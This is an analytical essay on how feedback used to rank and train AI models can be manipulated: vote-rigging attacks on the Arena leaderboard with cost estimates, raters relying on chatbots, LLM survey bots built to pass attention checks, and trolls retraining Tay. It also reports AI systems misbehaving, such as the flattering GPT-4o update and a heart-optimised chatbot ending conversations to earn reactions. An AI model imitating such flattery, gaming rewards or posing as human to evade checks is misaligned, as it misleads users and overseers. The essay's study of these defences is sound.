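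They tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. They treated 90% of the votes as already cast and used the rest to simulate other users voting during the attack. Hundreds of dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, climbed 15 places with rigging, but only one place when about 27,000 ordinary votes were added without it.

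The two papers count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every contest the attacker enters as a vote, so their hundreds of votes should be compared with Huang and colleagues' tens of thousands of interactions, not with the 696. Min and colleagues' attack needs far fewer interactions, but it depends on the attacker recognising many models correctly, and its most effective version also needs the full voting history. In its policy of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promises to publish only a fraction of its data.

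### What the defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues warned Arena in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did so a month later, both before publishing. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast one person could vote, and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. While working with Huang and colleagues, it began adding logins and another test to tell people from bots.

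None of these makes rigging impossible, so Huang and colleagues judge them by how much they add to the bill. The attacker pays once for the program that recognises the target, then for each account and for each action:

total cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of the program.

With no defences, one account is enough, actions are nearly free, and the total cost is about $440, almost all of it for the program. If the site allowed only 50 actions per account and accounts cost $0.50 each, the 45,000 actions would require 900 accounts. That would add $450, which would hardly deter someone who stood to win $15,000.

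Refusing to count repeated prompts would raise the cost of an attack much more. The attacker would need a new prompt and a newly trained program for each interaction, which would cost about $2.20 per interaction, or $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. However, the defence fails if the attacker can recognise the model without a specially trained program. A developer has an advantage here because it could record its own model's answers or hide a statistical mark in them.

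Arena can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this caught an attacker who always favoured the target model and voted at random in other contests, but missed one who used the public ranking to imitate ordinary voters in those contests. The researchers could catch the imitator by adding a little noise to the published ranking and looking for people whose votes followed its errors. But honest readers would see the same errors, and the ranking became less useful as the site added more noise.

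Huang and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire many people to vote, which would be almost impossible to prevent. They also warn that requiring a login may change who takes part and how they behave. This defence against dishonest newcomers could therefore change the pool of voters, if privacy-minded visitors left and those with a stake in the rankings stayed.

In the same paper, Arena stated that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking. This is useful evidence against a crude, large-scale attack before early 2025, but weaker evidence against a careful one, because the simulated imitator easily escaped detection. The statement also predates the June 2026 betting contracts.

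### At today's vote totals

Arena now has many more votes than the simulations used. Constantin reports more than 10 million head-to-head evaluations by June 2026, while Sacra gives a total of 82 million votes, though the two may be counting different things. If the number of dishonest votes needed grows in proportion to the total, moving a model from second to first would take about 4,000 dishonest votes and 265,000 interactions at 10 million total votes, or about 34,000 dishonest votes and 2.2 million interactions at 82 million.

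These estimates probably make Arena look safer than it is. A model's score is harder to shift when the model has more votes, and a new model starts with none. Arena's policy allows it to list a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. If a new model has won 55% of 3,000 votes, about 100 dishonest wins would raise its score by 10 points. A model with the same win rate over 77,509 votes would need about 2,500.

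Arena also shows new and leading models more often than others. Their scores settle sooner as a result, but an attacker also needs fewer interactions to vote for them. If a new model appeared in one contest out of ten, an attacker could cast 100 votes for it in about 1,000 interactions, instead of 6,500 at the old rate of one in 65.

The damage would also be hard to detect. With 3,000 votes, sampling error is about plus or minus 12 points, so a 10-point push could be mistaken for chance. Additional honest votes would shrink the advantage over the following weeks, which would help later readers of the ranking but not people who had lost bets that were already settled.

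### Careless voters and close races

Some votes are poor because the voter does not care. Zhao and colleagues found that if a tenth of the votes were careless or hostile, a model's rank could change by up to five places.

Random clicking distorts the scores differently from deliberate rigging. If a model would win 60% of its contests with careful voters, it has a lead of 70 points. If a tenth of voters click at random, it wins 59% and its lead shrinks to 63. When the same share of votes is random for every model, all the leads shrink but the order should mostly stay the same. The order becomes less reliable when two models are nearly level, or when careless voters share a habit, such as picking the longer answer without reading either.

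*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two of the 57,477 votes in one Arena dataset, or 0.003%, was enough to change the leader. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would have the most effect, so removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The top two models were probably about equally good, and the result is not evidence of rigging. But readers treat first place as different from second, and betting contracts depend on which model is first. In a race that close, a few voters with a stake in the result could decide it.

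### Tuning a model to please the voters

A developer can also climb the ranking without manipulating votes, by building a model that Arena's visitors like. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place. Meta released a different version to the public, which later ranked 32nd. Arena complained that Meta should have made the difference clearer. As far as anyone has shown, the votes for the experimental version were the honest opinions of ordinary visitors.

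Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena's rules favoured large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could withhold disappointing results. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all data from the site's contests. Such data helps developers train models for the kinds of questions visitors ask. When the researchers added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

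Testing many variants can inflate a score through luck alone. After 1,000 votes, a score's sampling error is typically about 11 points. If a company tested 27 equally good variants and published the highest score, that score would be about 22 points too high on average. Collecting new votes after the release removes this error, but if the variants really differ, the company keeps the advantage of having picked the one that best suits Arena's visitors.

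Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It pointed out that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and were open to every developer. It argued that a company that chose to run fewer tests had not been treated unfairly. It also defended testing as a way to learn which version people prefer. That defence is reasonable if the visitors' preferences resemble those of the model's eventual users.

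The April 2026 policy addresses several of these complaints, but developers may still test multiple variants in private. If a model was tested before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that launches a model early through Arena must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

### Who votes

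Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as a diverse global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give the share of each. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024), written by the researchers who built the site, is the fullest early account of them. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and about three-quarters of the conversations were in English. The researchers expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and acknowledged that this could bias the results.

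A site with 10 million visitors a month has almost certainly moved beyond that early crowd. The newcomers may well be more like the general public, in which case enthusiasts and any contributors with a stake in the rankings now make up a smaller share of visitors. But not all visitors vote. Sacra counts 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Part of the gap comes from a mode in which people chat with a single model and have nothing to vote on. The rest comes from people who could have voted and did not, and those who do vote may differ from them.

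These totals also don't show whether a few people cast a large share of the votes. Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like, although it has limited the rate of voting since at least 2024. A hundred people with a stake in the result would have little effect among 10 million visitors if each voted once, but they could contribute noticeably to a new model's score if they concentrated on it in the days before a contract settled.

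The April 2026 policy sets detailed rules for the companies whose models Arena ranks, but none about voters' identities or interests. It does not require AI company employees, or traders who have bet on the result, to disclose their interest or refrain from voting. There is no public evidence that such people have voted in large numbers or changed the ranking.

Arena could look for strategic voting by bettors in its own records. If it was happening, votes for models close to first place should become more lopsided in the hours before a betting contract settles, then return to normal. Arena could compare those hours with the same hours on other days, and check whether any change came from new accounts or from regular voters.

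## Paid raters: from crowd workers to specialists

Nearly anyone can take part in Arena, but paid raters have to be hired, so developers and labelling firms largely decide who is in the pool. Their choices have changed a lot since the first RLHF systems, when Anthropic recruited raters from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small tasks.

In October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific.

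Most of the work pays far less. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Rates for similar work vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows the labelling firm Surge AI advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, and Volga Partners advertising $24. Advertised rates may also overstate what people earn. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, data workers in the United States complain of unpaid training and unpaid waiting between tasks.

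The firms that connect raters with AI developers have become large businesses. Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment tool, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from companies that build AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. The Information obtained a financial document containing these figures, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises its report in Chinese. Mercor's rivals include Scale AI, the oldest of the large firms, Surge AI, which focuses on expert preferences, and Handshake AI, which recruits through universities.

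### Why developers wanted specialists

The shift from crowd workers to specialists is probably due mainly to better models. Almost anyone can tell a clear letter from a garbled one, but few people can tell whether a well-written contract clause would hold up in court. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer and lists expert judgments among the remedies.

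AI has also taken over some of the easier judging. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, gave AI judges almost the same written guidelines as its human raters, along with up to eight worked examples. If AI can do the routine comparisons for a fraction of the price, developers have more reason to spend their human-rating budget on the hard ones.

Cheap crowds can also cost more than their price per person suggests. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared 5,200 survey respondents from ten recruitment platforms. Platforms that maintain their own panels charged more per person but cost the least per answer of acceptable quality. The respondents were not judging AI models, but the same calculation should apply to any client who has to discard bad answers.

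All three reasons are the operator's. The pay then affects who chooses to take part, because a lawyer who would ignore a task at $15 an hour may accept it at $400.

Specialist raters have interests that general crowd workers lack. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying white-collar professionals to teach their own jobs to AI models. A lawyer might rate an answer more highly if it advises the user to consult a lawyer, and that higher rating might also be right. Li found the same trade-off between bias and expertise among grant reviewers.

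*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the available datasets often record when someone made a judgment but don't reliably identify who made it. This makes it hard for outsiders to measure how much the change in raters has affected the ratings.

### What a paid rater gains

Few paid raters have an obvious reason to care which model wins, but nearly all have reason to care about their hourly income, which can make their judgments less reliable without making them favour any model.

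A rater paid a fixed sum per task earns more per hour by working faster. At $1 for a task that takes four minutes, the rater makes $15 an hour. If a chatbot cuts the time to one minute, the rate rises to $60. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but a rater can still save effort by relying on a chatbot's answers.

Raters also gain from guessing what the client wants. Suppose a rater prefers answer A but expects 70% of colleagues to choose B. If the firm drops people who disagree with the others too often, B is the safer choice. Unlike a strategic rater, this rater is protecting a job and does not mind which answer wins, but the reward model still overestimates how popular B is. The Communications Workers of America report covers unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and sudden loss of access to work, among other problems, and each of these three would make guessing more tempting.

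High pay for specialists also tempts people to pose as specialists. At the rates above, someone who could pass as a lawyer or doctor at Surge AI would earn $276 an hour more than at Volga Partners. But high pay also gives honest specialists more to lose if a firm catches them cutting corners. It is unclear which effect is stronger. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a registered trial with about 3,000 Prolific workers, should show how economic conditions affect people's use of AI. It runs until the end of December 2026.

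### Raters who use chatbots

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first well-known estimate of how many crowd workers use a chatbot to do their work. They paid MTurk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and received 46 usable summaries from 44 people. They trained a program to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's, and it was right 99% of the time in tests. It flagged 21 of the 46 (46%) as more likely than not to be ChatGPT's work, and 15 (33%) with at least 98% confidence.

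The researchers had no earlier records for these workers. But ChatGPT had been released only six months earlier, so many had probably joined MTurk before then and changed their habits afterward.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found that about 30% of workers used a chatbot to write summaries when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking them not to, or making it harder by blocking copy and paste, cut that share by about half. But when workers were asked to avoid chatbots, their summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

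By 2025, the rate of suspected chatbot use among crowd workers depended heavily on the platform. That July and August, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two sites and recorded what people typed and pasted (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected chatbot use by 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 people on MTurk. They found no cases in a new group of 50 people on Prolific whom they asked not to use AI, but the difference is only four people and could be chance.

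The apparent rise in chatbot use on MTurk, from between a third and a half to 84%, doesn't necessarily mean that workers became less honest. The tasks and detection methods differed, and part of the rise could come from honest people leaving. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 workers use chatbots, and that 525 of the other 600 leave. The share using chatbots rises from 40% to 84% without anyone changing their habits. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that clients have moved to platforms with better quality controls, such as Prolific and CloudResearch, so some honest workers have probably left MTurk too.

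Many clients have noticed crowd workers using chatbots but don't know what to do about it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a chatbot. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, neither of which proves that a worker used a chatbot. Nearly 30% of the 44 took no action against the workers. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI for parts of their own survey responses.

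These studies mostly concern written answers, whereas a rater in a pairwise comparison only has to click. Relying on a chatbot can still change the result. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 raters and more than 7,000 labels, showed some raters a model's suggested label before they chose their own. Compared with raters who did the same work without suggestions, they were no faster but more confident, and their labels were closer to the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer that buys labels made this way to evaluate a model is partly grading the model against its own output.

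Raters who consult AI models are not always being dishonest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* allowed its human raters to do so, and a developer that permits this at least knows that the judgments it pays for may be AI-assisted.

### Automated respondents and shared accounts

A program can also do the whole job without a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building one that fills in online surveys. Each run gave it an invented identity, with an age, income, education and home state. It kept a record of its earlier answers, imitated a person's reading speed and typed letter by letter with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to expose careless people and simple bots. When a question demanded superhuman knowledge, such as reciting the US Constitution, it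 usually answered as if it didn't know.

Westwood also tested how such a program could be used to skew a poll. Normally, 86% of its answers named China as America's main military rival. After he added one sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China, the figure fell to 12%. He then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

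These results show that capture is possible, at least for someone who can get the program into the pool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that getting it in is the hard part. Westwood's program completed individual surveys, but a platform such as Prolific also checks identities and devices and compares a person's behaviour across many surveys. A fake participant would have to build a believable history without being flagged. The objection is sound, although one of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

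Two attempts to count automated respondents on real platforms disagree sharply. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found them in 11% to 16% of responses from MTurk and in 1% or fewer from every other provider it tested. Even those on MTurk behaved more like older bots than like modern AI. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, the share of participants who failed AI-detection tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms. However, 2.4% of the people whom the researchers tested in person also failed. If the tests caught every program, correcting for that error rate would put the true shares at about 4% to 40%. They could be lower, since people at home may pay less attention than people with a researcher in the room, and so fail more often.

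Prolific funded the lower estimate and supplied its detector. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes the detector as 100% accurate in the company's own tests. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. Most of the agents were widely available products, however, and a program built to evade detection might escape it more often. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders could not verify the findings because Prolific has not let other researchers use the detector.

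People seem to cause more of the quality problems than programs do. In the Prolific-funded study, differences in quality between platforms' human respondents mattered several times more than AI did. CloudResearch, which sells fraud detection and so has an interest in high numbers, reports that it flagged between 18% and 32% of respondents on three large platforms as problematic or fraudulent.

Xu and Malkin found that about 41% of their MTurk participants had internet addresses related to another participant's. Some may have shared a household or a privacy service, but one person running several accounts, or a group working together, would produce the same pattern. This is better evidence of new entrants than anything in the studies of chatbot use, because a second account at least nominally adds a member to the pool. It does not show that these people wanted a particular result, and the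 simplest explanation is that they could earn more money with more accounts.

None of these studies identifies a rater whom an outside party paid or directed to bias a model, and none was designed to. A real lawyer who took money from a rival developer would have a genuine identity and human typing habits, so they would pass as honest in every study.

### What the checks miss

Operators have several ways to check raters. Each catches some kinds of bad work and misses others.

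| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions with known answers | Random clicking | Chatbots, and people who are dishonest on only one topic |
| Agreement with other raters | Careless work | People who copy the same chatbot |
| Identity and location checks | Invented people | Real people who let someone else use their account |
| Records of typing and pasting | Pasted chatbot text | Judgments that need only a click, and programs that type |
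| Past approval rate | People with a bad record | People whose earlier clients noticed nothing |

Screening by approval rate did little for Xu and Malkin, who accepted only people with rates above 98% and still suspected most of those from MTurk. Pasting is also an ambiguous sign of ChatGPT use. Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers had pasted something while writing 41 of the 46 summaries, but it was often phrases from the original abstract, and even the looser version of their detection program attributed only 21 summaries to ChatGPT.

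Closer monitoring also creates problems. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 against Outlier, Scale AI's platform for raters. The complaints concern how much data Outlier collects through identity checks and screen monitoring, and whether it has lawful grounds for collecting it. Scale AI rejects the complaints, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not ruled. Like logins on Arena, intrusive checks may also change who stays in the pool.

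A more basic problem with test questions is that preference tasks usually have no true label, because raters may legitimately prefer different answers (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). A developer also cannot judge a rater by the finished model's performance, because the model reflects thousands of people's choices and the results arrive much later.

Operators therefore fall back on agreement between raters, which is often modest even among careful people. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), a second person labelled 400 items from one of Anthropic's early preference datasets as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Given how often each label occurred, the labellers probably agreed on about 70% of the items.

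Discarding comparisons on which raters disagree can almost erase a minority view from the data, even when every rater is careful and honest. Suppose that 20% of raters prefer blunt answers to diplomatic ones, and that the developer keeps only comparisons on which three randomly chosen raters agree. All three favour the diplomatic answer 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and the blunt one 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The developer therefore keeps 52% of the comparisons, and the blunt answer wins only about 1.5% of those.

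Scoring raters by agreement also rewards those who copy the same chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how far raters agree beyond what the chatbot's own labels explain. If the chatbot prefers answer A in 100 comparisons, two raters who copy it choose A every time, so their answers add no information to the chatbot's. Two careful raters might each choose B in 20 of those comparisons and overlap in 15, when chance would produce an overlap of only four. The extra overlap suggests that both noticed something real, but coordinated accounts could fake it.

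### Removing inconsistent raters

An operator can also check whether each rater's own scores are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings express no settled opinion, and that developers should test for this before training on the data. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm, then gave a reworded version of the same request a zero.

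Their most striking result concerns *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people hired through Prolific at $15 an hour rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each rater an inconsistency score for each theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random groups of the same rater's scores.

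An inconsistency score near 0 means a person rates everything in a theme alike, while a score near 1 means the theme makes no difference to their ratings. Raters who scored below the median judged prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the rest. When the researchers removed the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's appendix explains that the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from the whole pool, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts produce the headline figure of 18.6%, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and if the test covered more than that, the share that changed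 was smaller. Small panels' verdicts also change easily on close calls, and *PluriHarms* deliberately covers the whole range from harmless to harmful, including much that people dispute. Verdicts would probably change less often in everyday comparisons where one answer is clearly better.

A bigger problem is that careful raters can be scored as inconsistent. Suppose two people rate five prompts about privacy, some harmless and some serious. The first gives scores of 85, 90, 90, 95 and 90. The second gives 5, 20, 90, 95 and 15, because the details matter to them. If random groups of each person's scores have a variance of 1,500, the first person's inconsistency is about 0.01 and the second's is about 1. The filter would keep the first and remove the second, although the second may have read more carefully. This could explain part of the 13-point gap, since people who call everything in a theme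 harmful get both high averages and low inconsistency scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues have stronger evidence from people who judged the same request twice. In 281 cases, someone rated two differently worded versions of a request, and 17% of these pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. Inattention does not seem to explain all the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. The researchers also could not predict the inconsistency from age, education, politics or other traits, so an operator can't screen for it in advance. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better model.

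Even so, the result shows that an operator can substantially change a pool's verdicts just by choosing which honest raters to keep. Repeating some questions is a cheap and fairer way to choose. By the paper's estimate, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250.

Raters with a fixed agenda are likely to pass any consistency test, so removing the less consistent half of a pool could double their share of it.

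## Thumbs up and thumbs down: feedback from users of AI products

Developers hire raters, but anyone who uses a chatbot can also rate its answers by clicking a button under them. In an early version of ChatGPT, a thumbs up or thumbs down opened a box for comments, and users who asked for a second answer could mark it as better, worse or the same. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) notes that OpenAI used ratings of false answers, along with other comparisons, to train reward models for GPT-4. For the first weeks after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, OpenAI also ran a feedback contest with prizes of $500 in credits.

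### From a click to a reward

A click gives a developer less information than a paid comparison, because the user judges one answer without seeing an alternative. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how Meta turns such clicks into training data. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply to add a heart, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one.

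The researchers labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. A reply that a user liked but didn't react to therefore got the same label as one the user hated. About 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so a random sample of a million would contain about 1,000 hearts. To give the reward model enough examples to learn from, the researchers raised the share in its training data to 10%, or 100,000 hearts in a million replies. They then trained the chatbot on a weighted mix of the predicted heart score and two other scores, for helpfulness and safety, based on expert raters' judgments.

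Developers can also learn from what users do next, such as whether they continue the conversation or come back the next day. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) treated the tone of people's follow-up messages to an internal coding assistant at Google as feedback. About 7% of messages sounded negative and 1% positive, which gave the researchers more than 13 times as many signals as the thumbs buttons. But when they checked a sample by hand, the automatic labels were right only 75% of the time.

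Such signals also depend on why people chat. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares conversations from Arena, where people come to test models, with those from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. The Arena conversations were shorter and contained more odd or ill-defined tasks. A developer that trained on them would learn from people who behave differently from its customers.

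### The few who click

Nam and colleagues followed 372 Google developers for nine weeks. The developers sent an AI assistant about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 of its replies, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 developers rated anything and at least two-thirds never did. All 372 had used the assistant more than ten times, so even regular users seldom rated its replies.

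When ratings are this rare, a small group can supply a large share of them. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and ordinary users rate 0.6% of them, or 6,000. If 100 people with a stake in the result then rate 20 answers each, they supply 2,000 of the 8,000 ratings, or 25%. If ordinary users rated every answer, those 2,000 ratings would make up 0.2% of the total.

There is little good evidence on whether users who click thumbs up or thumbs down resemble those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu aimed their survey at people who had sent feedback through ChatGPT. Of the 526 respondents, more than three-quarters were under 35 and 63% were men. But they were recruited through AI forums and Prolific, which may explain much of this, and ChatGPT's other users in 2023 may also have been mostly young men.

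The evidence is clearer that people click more in some kinds of conversation than in others. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and that people often used them to end a chat warmly. Someone who uses the chatbot to fix a spreadsheet probably has much less influence on the reward model.

The pool may also lose its critics over time. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's thumbs-down rate was associated with 7% lower odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same rise in the rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds. Nam and colleagues found a similar but weak link between negative messages and leaving. These are only correlations, but if unhappy users tend to leave, ratings will improve without the product getting better.

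### Tay and the trolls

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that picked up language from the people who talked to it on Twitter and two messaging apps. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day Tay was praising Hitler and abusing feminists in its posts. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

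Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. The company had an interest in blaming outsiders, but hostile users clearly did change what Tay posted. How much they taught it is less clear. Users produced some of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning and doesn't necessarily affect what the bot tells anyone else.

Meta researchers later studied how a chatbot could learn from the public without learning from trolls. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used labels from simulated users to train a program to recognise unsafe messages. They took messages that crowd workers had labelled correctly and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of these users were helpers, who kept the correct labels, and half were trolls, who reversed 80% of theirs in the main test.

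The best filter first trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the labels in the rest. It discarded everything from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed any of the remaining users' labels that looked wrong. A user with eight suspicious labels out of ten is much easier to spot than a user with only one, which may be an honest mistake.

With only helpers, the finished program made errors on 4% of new messages. The table shows the results for two kinds of troll. The second kind wrote only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

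| What the researchers removed | Errors with trolls who reversed labels | Errors with trolls who called unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| All bad labels, using the true answers | 8% | 5% |

All three filters made the program perform worse against the second kind of troll than it did with no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because no honest user had labelled similar messages correctly, so the model had no correct labels to contradict the trolls' labels. A contributor with a stake in the answers could exploit the same weakness by rating answers on a topic few other people ask about.

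The filters can also discard honest feedback from users in the minority, as checks on agreement between paid raters do. Even in this test, where every label was either right or wrong, only about 54% of what the best filter flagged came from trolling. That share would be much lower in a product where trolls were rare.

The researchers then studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Crowd workers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. As before, looking at a user's other messages helped to identify the bad ones. The dataset contained no ratings by the users themselves, so although it is evidence that many people misbehave with chatbots, it isn't evidence that they rate dishonestly.

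### Honest ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, though no trolls are known to have been involved. OpenAI has not published the weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the ratings and other changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

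A made-up example shows how a modest weight on user ratings can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.7, while the signal based on users' ratings scores them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the developer ignores the ratings, training favours the frank answer. If the developer gives them a weight of 0.5, the frank answer scores 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.10 and the flattering one scores 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.15, so training favours the flattering answer.

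Nobody in this example lied or joined the pool to influence it. Doubling the number of honest raters would only let the developer measure the same taste for flattery more precisely. If a few contributors with a stake in the outcome had caused the problem, extra honest ratings would have diluted their influence.

The small user test that persuaded OpenAI to launch the update relied on the same kind of evidence: thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. People who enjoy flattery would approve of the model in this test just as they had in training. No check before launch specifically measured flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

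Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence that honest reactions can distort a model, because it included a comparison group. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with zero weight (about 128 per 100,000 replies, compared with 100), but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

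The model's replies were also more cheerful and contained about half as many follow-up questions. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of them, up from 0.7%, and the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason, apparently because people give hearts to goodbyes. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and casual companionship, where people had given most of them before.

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to its expert testers and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned an early test for users who volunteer to give feedback. The test may catch problems sooner, but the volunteers will probably be keener on the product than most users.

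### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands of people protested online within hours, and the company brought the old model back within days, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from the first nine days, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks.

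The campaign lasted much longer than that first wave. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts through March 2026, about ten per account. Posting surged in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed the model, and peaked in February 2026, when the company retired it from ChatGPT. This fits the prediction that people take part when they have the most to gain or lose.

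The campaigners were organised and open about what they wanted. About 11% of the posts Wu could classify were about collective action, such as petitions. This figure is approximate because Wu classified the posts with an AI model and had not finished checking the results. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) describes a global coalition of users and developers. Many posts objected to claims that the campaigners were addicts or fake accounts.

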